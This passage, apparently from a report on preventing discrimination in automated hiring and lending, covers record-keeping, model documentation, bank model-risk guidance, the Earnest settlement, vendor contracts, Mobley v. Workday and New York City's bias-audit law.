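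| Complaints | What the person objected to, and what the organisation did | Staff who look for patterns |

Version history is easy to neglect. Suppose a lender refuses an applicant in May and updates its model in July, and the applicant complains in October. Without the old version, nobody can find out how it treated this applicant, or whether it refused many others from the same group.

US lenders generally have to keep application records for 25 months, and the Federal Reserve (1997) applied the same period to lenders' voluntary tests for discrimination. Colorado's new act will require three years. Borrowers may take longer than that to default, so a lender that wants to compare its predictions with the results should keep some data for the life of the loan. An organisation that buys its software will need to get several of these records from the supplier.

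### A specimen entry

This entry comes from a fictional lender that found a gap in its approval rates and changed one input:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Personal loans, version 3.1, in use from 1 June 2026 |
| Problem | Version 3.0 approved 62% of white and 46% of Black applicants: ratio 0.74, z = 7.2, with 1,000 applicants in each group |
| Group data | Race estimated from surname and address, so the true gap may be wider |
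| Likely cause | The model rewards very old credit accounts, which fewer Black applicants have |
| Option 1 | Remove account age: ratio 0.83, expected profit down 4% |
| Option 2 | Treat all accounts older than ten years as ten years old: ratio 0.82, expected profit down 1% |
| Option 3 | Keep version 3.0 |
| Decision | Option 2, because option 1 exceeds the 2% limit on lost profit that the credit committee set on 3 March, before the tests |
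| Result on new cases | 61% and 50% approved: ratio 0.82 |
| Approval | Head of credit risk, 20 May. The compliance officer preferred option 1 |
| Still open | The ratio is below 0.90. The data science team will search again by 30 September |

The rejected options matter as much as the chosen one, because they let a reader see that removing account age would have raised the ratio by only another 0.01 and lost four times as much profit. The date the profit limit was set also matters, because managers could have set it after the tests to justify the result they wanted.

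Few organisations have a standard form for such entries. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), which proposes one, notes that researchers have hardly studied how to document bias mitigation. Established formats mostly describe the data or the finished model.

### Datasheets, model cards and technical documentation

In *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), Gebru and colleagues proposed that whoever creates a data set should also write a datasheet describing it. The datasheet answers questions about why the data exist, what they contain, how people collected, cleaned and labelled them, what uses they suit, and how they are distributed and maintained. A datasheet for the data on the retail chain's 900 past trainees, for example, would show that very few were over fifty.

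A model card describes a trained model in a few pages. Mitchell and colleagues proposed this voluntary format in 2019. The card covers the model's intended uses, limitations and performance under different conditions, which can include separate results for women and men or for different age groups.

The EU AI Act requires more extensive technical documentation. Before a developer puts a high-risk system on the market, it has to describe the system's purpose and design, where the training data came from, how people labelled and cleaned them, and how users can oversee the system. It must also state how it measured potentially discriminatory effects and include dated, signed test reports. The developer has to keep all this available to the authorities for ten years, but applicants do not receive it. This duty starts in December 2027, along with the other high-risk duties.

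### Model risk management in banks

Banks were documenting their models long before anyone proposed model cards. In 2011, two US bank regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), issued guidance known as SR 11-7. They defined model risk as the potential for adverse consequences from decisions based on incorrect or misused model outputs. They also asked for documentation detailed enough for people unfamiliar with a model to understand how it works, what it assumes and where it fails.

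A bank that follows this method first lists the model in an inventory. The developers record its purpose, data, assumptions and test results. Other experts then validate the model by checking whether its design makes sense and comparing its predictions with actual outcomes. The bank keeps monitoring the model in use, and adjusts or rebuilds it if the errors exceed preset limits. The guidance calls the critical review "effective challenge". Reviewers need expertise, independence and enough influence to force a change, which Amsterdam's Participation Council did not have.

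On 17 April 2026, three US regulators replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). A footnote excludes generative AI, such as language models, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks on its own, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers other AI, such as a machine-learning credit score. Each bank has to decide for itself how to control an excluded system, such as a language model that reads loan applications. According to the OCC's *Bulletin 2026-13* (2026), the regulators planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including the excluded kinds.

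The new guidance is also looser. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and regulators will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it, though they can still act if poor model management leads to legal violations or unsafe practices. Its passage on documentation is two sentences long. CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) reports that the change also retired separate 1997 guidance on credit scoring. Regulators' examinations strongly motivated the lenders that Black and colleagues studied, so guidance that banks can ignore without criticism may weaken work on fairness.

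Model risk management was designed to protect the bank, not its applicants. SR 26-2 defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences. A model that rejects 40% of the reliable borrowers in one group may cost the bank little apart from some lost business and the risk of a lawsuit, so the bank could rate it as low-risk. The method is still useful because it provides an inventory, independent reviewers and regular tests, but a bank that wants to find discrimination has to add separate results for each group.

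### Do records change what people notice and do?

No published study appears to have tested whether hiring or credit systems with good records discriminate less than similar systems without them. Researchers have instead studied whether engineers notice problems, what developers write down and how employees respond to record-keeping.

Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, tested whether datasheets help engineers notice ethical problems. The 23 participants spent about 25 minutes planning a face-recognition system for a chain of jewellery shops that wanted to identify repeat thieves and suspicious behaviour. They all received 171 photographs, of which about 89% appeared to show white people and 71% men. Eleven participants, chosen at random, also received a datasheet acknowledging that the source of the photographs was heavily white and male.

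Seven of the 11 engineers with a datasheet raised an ethical problem without prompting, compared with four of the 12 without one. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide about one time in five. One engineer dismissed much of the datasheet as irrelevant, but began to feel uncomfortable after reading that nobody had analysed the effects on the people in the photographs.

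Engineers who noticed the problem disagreed about how to fix it. Some wanted the photographs to match the mix of customers in the shops, while others wanted equal numbers from each group. Two considered darkening the pictures of light-skinned people, though one of them soon decided against it.

At the end, Boyd asked directly about ethical or legal issues. By then, 22 of the 23 engineers had named at least one. Asking directly in a project meeting might therefore achieve much of what a datasheet does, with less work. However, Boyd warns that people asked the same question every time may start answering "no" out of habit.

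The experiment did not involve hiring or credit, and it took place in July 2020, when protests over the killing of George Floyd had put race and policing in the news. Boyd tested only the effect of reading a datasheet, not whether writing one helps the creators of a data set anticipate ethical issues, a hope mentioned in the machine learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021). Boyd's datasheet also openly described the imbalance in the photographs.

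Developers' own documents are often less informative. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, analysed 32,111 model cards from 2022 on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. About 74% of the cards had a section on training, but only 17% had one on limitations and 15% had one on evaluation. Among cards for the 100 most downloaded models, 39% had a section on limitations and 47% had one on evaluation. Developers who reported test results tended to give a single figure for everybody, which can hide poor performance for a particular group.

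Only 2% of the cards had a section on environmental impact, and software had apparently written about 85% of those sections automatically. An employer or lender could likewise have its testing software write each group's selection rates into the file, so that nobody can forget them or quietly leave them out.

The cards describe publicly shared models, so a bank's files may be more complete. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, 2025), a smaller and newer review, reached a similar conclusion. It compared ethical guidelines with existing documentation, including ten model cards, and found that developers emphasised what their models could do and how reliable they were, but overlooked fairness.

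Liang and colleagues also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Weekly downloads rose by 29% in one batch, while downloads in a comparison group did not change significantly. The cards made no clear difference in the other batch. Even a consistent increase in downloads would not show that documentation makes users more careful, only that it attracts them.

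Record-keeping seems to affect behaviour inside organisations, though not always as intended. In *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) surveyed 100 people who build, manage or use algorithmic systems. Fifty-eight said that keeping records had changed their organisation, and 50 of them considered the change positive. But 23 reported that employees had resisted or evaded the record-keeping. One described colleagues who altered information in bulk to meet their targets and changed it back after the audit.

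These are people's own impressions, and most of the organisations kept records to monitor performance, not to prevent discrimination. Still, because data were altered, the system should as a precaution log every change to a record, with the date and the person who made it, and keep the earlier version.

A complete file may also be too long for the people who have to act on it. Three of Boyd's participants commented on the datasheet's length and set it aside before returning to it. Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025), in *Impact Assessment Card*, asked 235 people to write an email for or against a proposed AI system, using either a full impact assessment or a short card listing the main risks and benefits. Those with the card worked faster and wrote better emails. The researchers were testing their own card, so an independent test would be useful, but adding a one-page summary to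 the front of the file takes little effort.

### The Earnest settlement

In July 2025, the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle a case about its lending software and other practices, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025). Earnest denied the allegations, and no court ruled on them. The settlement agreement, *Assurance of Discontinuance*, sets out in unusual detail what records a regulator expects.

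The attorney general alleged that Earnest had failed to test its models for disparate impact. Until September 2017, its model for refinancing student loans used the average default rate associated with an applicant's college, which penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. Until June 2023, Earnest also automatically refused applicants who did not have at least a green card, the US permit for permanent residence.

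Poor records allegedly made matters worse at Earnest. Until 2018, underwriters, the employees who assess loan applications, could override the model, but Earnest had no written policy for such exceptions and did not routinely record them. It then designed another model at least partly to reproduce decisions from this process, much as Franglen's program at St George's had reproduced the selectors' choices. When employees refused an applicant, they had to pick the reason from a menu that lacked some of the real reasons, including factors related to education, so some applicants received a wrong explanation.

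The agreement requires an oversight team with a named chair, and a way for employees to report concerns about bias without repercussions. Earnest must test its models every year, and again after events such as an update or a credible complaint from an employee. It must keep an inventory that lists each model's training data, algorithms, settings, dates of use and test results. It must also stop using college default rates and college rankings.

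For each application, Earnest has to keep a record of the inputs, the model's prediction, how it used the prediction, the decision and the interest rate. If it made the loan, it also keeps the repayment history. It must keep documentation of its decisions for four years. An investigator could use these data to recalculate approval rates and check calibration without relying on Earnest's own summary.

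However, the agreement sets no maximum gap between groups. Earnest must comply with anti-discrimination law and report to the attorney general for several years, but the gap could stay almost the same even if Earnest keeps excellent records.

### Can a file protect the organisation and leave the results unchanged?

In the Earnest case, company policy required the compliance officer to receive written confirmation that each new lending criterion complied with fair lending rules. One of the attorney general's allegations was that the officer never received any.

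Sociologists call such measures symbolic compliance. Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) argue in *When organizations rule* that policies and grievance procedures first become signs of fairness within organisations, and that courts then accept them as such. In a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999, they found that judges increasingly inferred from the mere presence of such procedures that an employer had not discriminated. This was most likely when the plaintiffs had little power, and when the legal theory required judges to rule on something about the organisation that they could not observe.

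A thick file on a credit model could have the same effect. A judge might be impressed by the impact assessment, the model card and the signatures, even though the lender still refuses a disproportionate share of applicants from one group. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) makes the related criticism that current documentation of algorithms is better suited to developers who want to demonstrate compliance than to the public.

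The study by Edelman and colleagues is about personnel procedures, and its most recent court opinions date from 1999, so it does not establish how courts will treat files about software. It also suggests that the danger is greatest in cases about an employer's intentions, which judges cannot observe and where an impressive file may therefore help the employer most. Claims of indirect discrimination rest on selection rates, which judges can observe, so a file without those rates should carry less weight. More cases will depend on intention as the US government retreats from liability for indirect discrimination.

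The best reply to the objection is to make records easy to check. Anyone with access to the applications can recalculate an approval ratio of 0.82 to see whether it is right, but they can't check a statement that a lender "takes fairness seriously". The law can help by rewarding the content of records. California and Connecticut both let tests for bias count as evidence, and California's rules allow courts to weigh the quality of those tests, which requires reading the records.

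### Will written findings be used in court?

Many organisations fear that honest records will help the other side in a lawsuit. HR Law Watch's *AI in Workforce Decisions* (2026) warns employers that a bias audit can become the plaintiff's "Exhibit A". The fear is reasonable, particularly for an employer that found a gap and did nothing about it.

Lawyers usually advise employers to run such tests through legal counsel so that attorney-client privilege, which keeps confidential legal advice out of court, protects the results. This worked for Workday, the supplier of screening software. According to the law firm Duane Morris (2026), a federal magistrate judge refused on 29 May 2026 to make Workday hand over its bias-testing data, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Workday did have to produce some of its own workforce records (CDF Labor Law,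 2026).

Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* distinguishes tests run for legal advice from tests run for business or regulatory purposes, which the ruling does not protect. Routine monthly monitoring is probably closer to business or regulatory testing. Other courts may decide differently.

Under Regulation B, the US rules on equal credit, the CFPB's *Incentives for self-testing and self-correction* makes the results of a lender's voluntary test privileged if the lender corrects any likely violation. A lender could, for example, send in pairs of people who pose as borrowers and differ only in race. But the privilege does not cover reviews of loan files, with or without statistical analysis, as the Federal Reserve explained when it introduced the rule. It therefore excludes the most useful test of a credit model, a comparison of approval rates among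 real applicants. A lender also loses the privilege if it publishes the results or uses them in its defence, according to the trade website BankersOnline.

Secrecy also prevents developers from fixing gaps that only the lawyers know about. As a compromise, the National Law Review recommends that lawyers first direct a confidential assessment and that the organisation then write unprivileged summaries for regulators. This protects candid discussion, but it could also produce the kind of file that Edelman and colleagues worry about, one that omits bad news.

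Avoiding records is a poor defence. A claimant can often obtain application data through the court and calculate the selection rates, and in the Earnest case the attorney general treated the absence of tests as a violation in itself. When the Federal Reserve wrote its rule in 1997, some commenters wanted lenders to be required to keep records of a voluntary test only if they intended to claim the privilege. The Federal Reserve pointed out that this would let a lender throw away the records of a test that had found violations, and it kept the 25-month requirement.

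An organisation is most exposed when its files record a finding but no response. Before each test, it should decide what it will do about a bad result. It should then record the result and the response together in its ordinary files, and separately ask its lawyers whether any remaining gap is legal. The specimen entry would be uncomfortable to read out in court because it records a ratio of 0.82 and a disagreement with the compliance officer. But it would also show that the lender found the problem itself, compared the options and set a date to try again.

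## What can an organisation do when it buys the system from a supplier?

A lender needs access to a model to compare several versions of it and record its choice. Many employers and lenders lack this access because they buy or rent their software. They see each applicant's score but not how the model produced it, and they cannot remove a suspicious input and retrain the model.

The supplier, which is usually also the developer, knows the training data, the inputs and every version of the model, but it often does not know the applicants' race or age, whom the employer hired or how those people performed. According to Bommasani and colleagues, pymetrics, which supplied game-based tests, could ask applicants about characteristics such as race or age only if the employer allowed it. To calculate selection rates by group, somebody has to combine the supplier's scores with the buyer's information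 about its applicants, and this may never happen if the contract does not provide for it.

### Why software can pass the supplier's test and fail at one employer

A supplier can test its software on the combined data of all its customers. Suppose it has ten customers, each with 1,000 male and 1,000 female applicants:

| | Men recommended | Women recommended | Adverse impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
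| Nine employers combined | 4,500 of 9,000 (50%) | 4,410 of 9,000 (49%) | 0.98 |
| The tenth employer | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 0.60 |
| All ten | 5,000 of 10,000 (50%) | 4,710 of 10,000 (47.1%) | 0.94 |

The supplier can truthfully report a ratio of 0.94, well above the four-fifths threshold. But at the tenth employer, the system would have recommended 200 more women if it had recommended women at the same rate as men.

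Pymetrics' own researchers analysed data combined across positions and found no gap that would prompt scrutiny under US rules, so they missed the adverse impact that Bommasani and colleagues later found in individual positions. Combining only similar jobs still hid much of it. In computing and mathematical occupations, the overall ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the threshold, but the software had an adverse impact in 8 of the 48 positions.

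One reason for such differences is that a supplier may build a separate model for each customer. At pymetrics, an employer influenced its model mainly by choosing which current employees the model learned from. An employer that chose a very uniform group could therefore get a worse model than other customers had.

The same model can also produce different gaps at different cut-offs. Suppose men's and women's scores both follow a bell curve with the same spread, but the women's average is a fifth of a standard deviation lower. If the cut-off is the men's average, 50% of men and 42% of women pass, so the ratio of the women's pass rate to the men's is 0.84. If an employer raises the cut-off until only 10% of men pass, about 6.9% of women pass and the ratio falls to 0.69. A supplier's test at the first cut-off would mislead an employer that uses the second. This matters in practice because some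 pymetrics customers divided applicants into two categories, while others used three colours or five bands.

### What suppliers disclose

In 2020, Raghavan and colleagues reviewed the practices and public claims of 18 suppliers of pre-employment tests. They found that suppliers differed substantially in how they validated their tests and how much attention they gave to adverse impact, according to *Applied and Filtered* (2026). *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026), which also summarises the review, describes the evidence for suppliers' fairness claims as limited and not comparable. The review is now mainly of historical interest because it predates the use of chat models to read résumés.

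pymetrics has since been unusually open. It published research, paid outside researchers to inspect seven of its models, and gave Bommasani and colleagues its data without any right to edit or veto their findings. The outside researchers confirmed that pymetrics had constrained those seven models during training to avoid adverse impact. Yet gaps arose in use anyway. A buyer therefore needs results from actual use as well as an accurate account of the supplier's precautions. Bommasani and colleagues also worry that their findings may discourage other suppliers from sharing data.

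Workday, a large supplier of screening software, has said that it rigorously tests its products to confirm that they do not harm protected groups (quoted in Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). A customer cannot assess this claim without seeing selection rates.

A published bias audit may not help much either. New York City's guidance on its audit law lets a supplier give the auditor data from many employers, and its example calculation appears to combine all of that data. An employer's own applicants could therefore make up a tiny share of the data in the audit it receives.

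From January 2027, an act passed by the Colorado General Assembly will require developers to describe to deployers the software's intended uses, known harmful uses and known limitations, and the categories of data used to train it. Developers must also explain how to monitor the software and conduct human reviews, and notify deployers of updates likely to change the results materially. They can still protect trade secrets.

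This list does not expressly include selection rates by group. If a developer already knows of a gap between groups, it might have to mention it as a known risk, but the section on documents does not require it to look for one. An employer in Colorado will still have to ask the developer for these rates.

### What to put in the contract

A buyer has most influence before it signs. These terms would give it what it needs to test the software and respond to the results:

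| Term | What the supplier agrees to | Why the buyer needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Test results by group | Applicant numbers and selection rates for each similar job, at the buyer's planned cut-off | A combined ratio can hide a gap in one job |
| Data for local testing | Every applicant's score, with the date, settings and model version | The buyer can match the scores with its own records |
| Origin of each feature | The name of the company that built it, and a description of the training data | The supplier may be reselling another company's model |
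| Notice of updates | At least 30 days' warning of changes that could affect scores, with new test results | An update can make earlier tests irrelevant |
| Audit rights | Access for an independent tester whom the buyer chooses | The supplier has an interest in a favourable result |
| Pilot and exit | A trial before launch, and cancellation without penalty if the software fails | The buyer can act on a bad result |

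Suppliers may object that these terms expose trade secrets. Most of the terms do not require the supplier to disclose source code or the model's internal settings, because a buyer can calculate selection rates from scores alone. An independent tester who needs to see more can sign a confidentiality agreement.

The pilot should begin with past applications. The retail chain in the earlier example could have the software score last year's 20,000 applications without showing the scores to recruiters. No applicant would lose an interview, and the chain could compare the software's selection rates with those of its recruiters. It should then run a limited trial on new applications, because applicants change and recruiters may respond unexpectedly to a ranking. In Amsterdam, problems appeared at this second stage even though the corrected model had done well on old cases.

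A pilot also has to be large enough to detect a difference in pass rates. Suppose the software passes 30% of men and 24% of women, a ratio of 0.80. The chain needs about 860 applicants of each sex to have an 80% chance of getting a statistically significant result. With 20,000 applications, it can do this easily, but an employer with 100 applicants cannot do it alone. That employer could ask for separate results from other employers that use the same model for the same kind of job at a similar cut-off.

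Small employers may also be unable to negotiate. Workday says more than 11,500 organisations use its software, so it has little reason to rewrite a contract for one of them. A small employer can still choose another supplier or leave the scoring features off. Workday told the court that its customers can enable, disable or ignore these features.

The employer should record which features it switched on, the settings it used and the dates each feature was on. Disputes over this information have become central to a lawsuit against Workday.

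### Mobley v. Workday

*Mobley v. Workday* is a leading American test case on whether a supplier can be liable for discrimination caused by its software. No court has found that Workday discriminated against anyone. The main rulings so far concern which claims can proceed and who can join them.

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday in 2023. He has a finance degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college. He alleged that he had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform since 2017 and been rejected for all of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Another was for a job at Hewlett Packard whose requirements allegedly matched the contract work he was already doing there.

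Mobley claimed that Workday had intentionally discriminated by race and age, and that its software had a disparate impact by race, age and disability. Workday replied that the federal laws he relied on did not cover it because it was only a software supplier.

Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected that defence in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* of 12 July 2024. The federal laws define "employer" to include an employer's agents. Lin held that a supplier can be an agent if employers delegate a traditional hiring function to it, such as rejecting candidates or recommending whom to interview. This applies whether a person or a program carries out the function.

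The ruling does not cover every software company. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to filter out everyone over forty, the company that made the spreadsheet is not an agent, because its program does not take part in the choice. The same applies to an email provider whose service delivers the rejection.

Lin also described a gap that would exist without this rule. Suppose a supplier knowingly sells employers a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and the employers do not know it does this. The employers have no intention to discriminate, so if the supplier could not be liable as an agent, it appeared that nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination.

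Lin let the disparate-impact claims proceed but dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, because Mobley had alleged no facts suggesting that Workday wanted to discriminate. Knowing about a discriminatory effect is not enough to prove intent. Lin also rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, since Mobley had found the vacancies himself and had not shown that Workday recruited candidates. At this stage, judges assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the ruling established only that some claims were plausible.

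Four more applicants over forty then joined Mobley. On 16 May 2025, Lin allowed them to invite others nationwide to join the age claim. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) explains that this step requires little more than a plausible claim that the applicants are in a similar position. Its only direct consequence is that eligible people are notified and can choose to join the group, called a collective. After both sides have gathered evidence, the employer or supplier can ask the court to break up the collective, and the judge then examines more strictly whether its members are in a similar position.

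Workday argued that employers used its software differently and that applicants had different qualifications. Lin decided that these differences did not prevent a preliminary certification, because all the applicants shared the question of whether the software disadvantaged people over forty. More than 15,000 people have joined the collective, which Workday speculated could include hundreds of millions.

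*Workday, AI Hiring Plaintiffs Dispute Need For Immediate Appeal* (Mealey's, 2026) reported that in April 2026 the two sides disagreed over the need for an immediate appeal on whether the federal age discrimination law allows such a claim. Lin had already held that job applicants can claim disparate impact under that law, but Workday had cited appeals courts elsewhere that disagreed. The age claim could therefore fail on a point of law, regardless of the software's results.

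On 22 June 2026, Lin ruled that California's anti-discrimination law could apply to applicants and jobs outside the state, because Workday allegedly directed its conduct from its California headquarters. According to Sellers, she also allowed a claim to proceed that the software uses signs such as employment gaps as proxies for disability. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds.

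The plaintiffs also want to bring class actions over race, sex, age and disability. Unlike a collective, a class can include people who have not signed up. On 10 November 2026, Workday opposed this and asked Lin to break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes both filings.

Workday argues that it made none of the hiring decisions, and that a judge would have to examine each job separately to decide whether it acted as an agent. The disputed features compare résumés with job postings, measure how well applications match a vacancy, and find past applicants for recruiters. Workday says two companies built them using different data, and that each customer chooses whether to use them. It also argues that there is no evidence that the software scored, sorted, ranked or screened most of the people in the collective action.

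Workday adds that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and the nearly 500 that had not. This weakens the argument that a large number of rejections implies biased software. But the comparison is weak evidence about age, because most applicants for any popular job are rejected or hear nothing. A better test would compare the selection rates of older and younger applicants at both kinds of employer.

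Nobody in Mobley v. Workday has published such a comparison. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data from the company contained no ages, and gave no opinion on whether the software caused any gap. Ages could be estimated roughly from graduation years, and Mobley's résumé gave his as 1995, but many older applicants leave them out.

Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the collective, its members will have to pursue their claims individually, and few could afford to do that over a single rejection. Neither result would establish whether the software discriminates.

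### Kistler v. Eightfold

Another lawsuit, *Kistler v. Eightfold*, rests on consumer reporting law, which entitles a refused borrower to see a credit report and dispute errors in it. The case does not depend on proving a gap between groups. Eightfold sells software that profiles and scores job applicants. The plaintiffs sued in California in January 2026, alleging that Eightfold did this without adequate disclosure, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*.

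If the courts accept this argument, job applicants could gain similar rights over hiring scores. Like lenders' refusal notices, these rights would do more to correct mistakes than to reveal accidental discrimination. But they could give applicants evidence that the software scored them. Workday says most people in the age collective lack that evidence.

### How is fault divided between developer and deployer?

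The two lawsuits and Colorado's act make a supplier responsible in different ways:

| Source of liability | When the developer may be liable | What the deployer answers for |
|---|---|---|
| Federal discrimination law, as applied in *Mobley* | Employers delegated a hiring function to its software, which had an unlawful effect | Its own hiring decisions, even if it delegated them |
| Consumer reporting law, as argued in *Kistler* | It created profiles and scores without the required disclosures | Not the focus of the claim against Eightfold |
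| Colorado's act, for breaches of state discrimination law | The deployer used the software as the developer intended, and the software materially influenced the decision | Its own acts and omissions, including unintended uses |

The rulings in *Mobley* have not settled how a supplier and an employer would share the damages, but Colorado's act expressly divides them by fault. If a court awards an applicant $100,000 and finds the developer 70% at fault and the employer 30%, the developer's share is $70,000 and the employer's is $30,000. The act does not itself allow the applicant to collect the whole sum from either of them, although other laws may.

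In Colorado, a contract normally cannot make one party pay for the other's discrimination. For example, if a supplier's standard terms require employers to reimburse it for any discrimination claim, that clause would normally be void for damages the supplier owes because of its own conduct. Both sides can still buy insurance. An employer takes on more risk if it uses software for something the developer did not intend, such as choosing warehouse workers with a model sold for choosing managers.

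Under Colorado's act, using automated software is no defence to a discrimination claim. Mills reports that Connecticut adopted a similar rule for employers, which applies from October 2026.

The case for making suppliers liable is that they can correct a fault for all their customers at once, and that buyers often cannot see the fault. The case against is that suppliers do not control which features an employer uses, where it sets the cut-off or whether recruiters follow the ranking. Fear of lawsuits may also make suppliers less willing to share test results.

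Dividing liability by fault seems the fairest solution, because both sides influence the result. But to establish what each side did, a court needs the test results, any warnings the supplier gave and a record of the settings the employer used. In the case of the software with a ratio of 0.84 at one cut-off and 0.69 at a higher one, most of the fault is probably the supplier's if it tested only the lower cut-off and assured customers that any setting was safe. If the supplier warned against the higher cut-off and the employer used it anyway, most of the fault is the employer's.

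## Does reporting to regulators or the public work?

A court can order suppliers and employers to hand over their test results, but most cases of accidental discrimination never reach court. Some laws therefore require organisations to report even if nobody sues.

Organisations may report to a regulator, to the public or to the person affected. A regulator can compare many organisations, ask for more data and impose penalties, so an employer that expects someone to read its figures has a reason to fix a gap before reporting it. Publication can put pressure on an organisation because applicants may avoid an employer with poor results, buyers may prefer a fairer supplier, and journalists or lawyers may notice a pattern. Notices to the person affected, like those that Colorado law and US credit law require after a refusal, help that person correct a mistake but don't show how a group was treated.

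New York City's Local Law 144 is the main test of whether reporting to the public works. It made the city the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software, according to Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024).

### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* forbids employers from screening candidates with certain software unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The auditor must not have helped develop or use the software, and must have no financial interest in the employer or the supplier. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023.

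The auditor calculates the adverse impact ratio by sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of these, such as Black women. If the software scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor counts everyone above the median score as successful. The audit does not have to cover age or disability.

The employer must publish a summary of the audit on its website, including the audit's date, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, the rates and ratios, and the number of people whose sex or race was unknown. At least ten business days before using the software, the employer must also tell candidates who live in the city that it will be used and which qualifications it will assess. Candidates can ask for a different selection process, but the city's rules do not require the employer to offer one.

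Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio between the selection rates of different groups. An employer whose software selects women at half the rate of men complies if it publishes that result, although it may be breaking other anti-discrimination laws.

Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, without needing an official's approval. The law covers software if an employer relies solely on its output, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose two employers use the same program to score applicants. One gives the score 40% of the weight, and the interview and references 30% each. The other gives the score and the interview 50% each. The law covers the first employer's use of the program but not the second's, as long as the second never lets the score overrule the interview.

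The penalty is at most $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use and each failure to give notice counts as a separate violation. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, though they note that the law does not say whether a violation is per system, per applicant or per job posting. An employer that saw a 1% chance of paying that maximum would expect to lose about $5,500 a year, while a discrimination lawsuit could cost far more.

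### What researchers found on employers' websites

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search for audits and notices as if they were looking for a job. The students had up to 30 minutes for each of 391 employers. Only 18 employers had posted an audit, and 13 had posted a notice. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

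The students often clicked through more than 15 pages without finding anything. Some employers had put their audits in a page footer or among privacy notices and diversity statements. The students also mistook other documents for audits, even though they had training that ordinary applicants do not get.

These numbers cannot show how many employers broke the law. An employer with no audit that outsiders could find might not use such software, might have decided that the law does not cover how it uses it, might be waiting for an auditor, or might have posted the audit somewhere hard to find. A missing notice is even less conclusive, because an employer can send notices to candidates by email or post. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider can count the employers that comply but cannot identify those that do not.

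The researchers asked employers for an explanation, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. One company that used such software elsewhere had stopped using it for jobs in New York City. Whether that helped applicants depends on how fair the company's recruiters are.

Some employers seem to have hidden bad results. In a related study by Groves and colleagues, several auditors said clients had paid for an audit of software covered by the law and then declined to publish it. Wright and colleagues found an employer that had removed its audit from its website. An archived copy showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though the employer may have stopped using the software in New York.

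Only nine of the 386 ratios in the audits that Wright and colleagues did find were below 0.8. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that threshold. If both are right, the published audits make hiring software look much fairer than it is.

### How good are the published audits?

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) reports less favourable results from a larger collection. The researchers spent hundreds of hours searching for every audit published up to early November 2024. They found 116, in 44 reports, and 53% of these audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This does not contradict the earlier count, because an audit may report more than a dozen ratios and needs only one below 0.8 to count towards the 53%. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, rather than by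 sex alone.

Many of those groups are very small, which makes their ratios unreliable. In one of the city's own example calculations, three of 12 Asian women scored above the median, which gave them a ratio of 0.33. If one more had done so, the ratio would have been 0.44. The auditor divides each group's rate by the rate of the most successful group, which can also be small. In this example, two groups tie for the highest rate, and one of them has only four members. When an auditor compares many small groups, the highest rate is likely to be partly luck, and this lowers every other group's ratio.

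The rules let auditors leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This avoids some meaningless figures but can hide a problem. In the city's other main example, the only ratio below 0.8 is for the 17 Native American women, who make up less than 1% of applicants, so an auditor could omit it. The summary would still have to give their number and selection rate, from which a reader could work out the ratio. Wright and colleagues found that 20% of the ratios were missing for this reason, mostly those of Indigenous groups. To assess such small groups, an auditor would need several years of data or a different kind of test.

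Missing information about applicants causes larger errors. Gerchick and colleagues report that 83% of audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and a few lacked it for most of them. They calculated how far this could change a ratio by assuming that all the unknown applicants belonged to one group:

lowest possible selection rate = people selected ÷ (applicants + unknown applicants)

highest possible selection rate = (people selected + unknown applicants) ÷ (applicants + unknown applicants)

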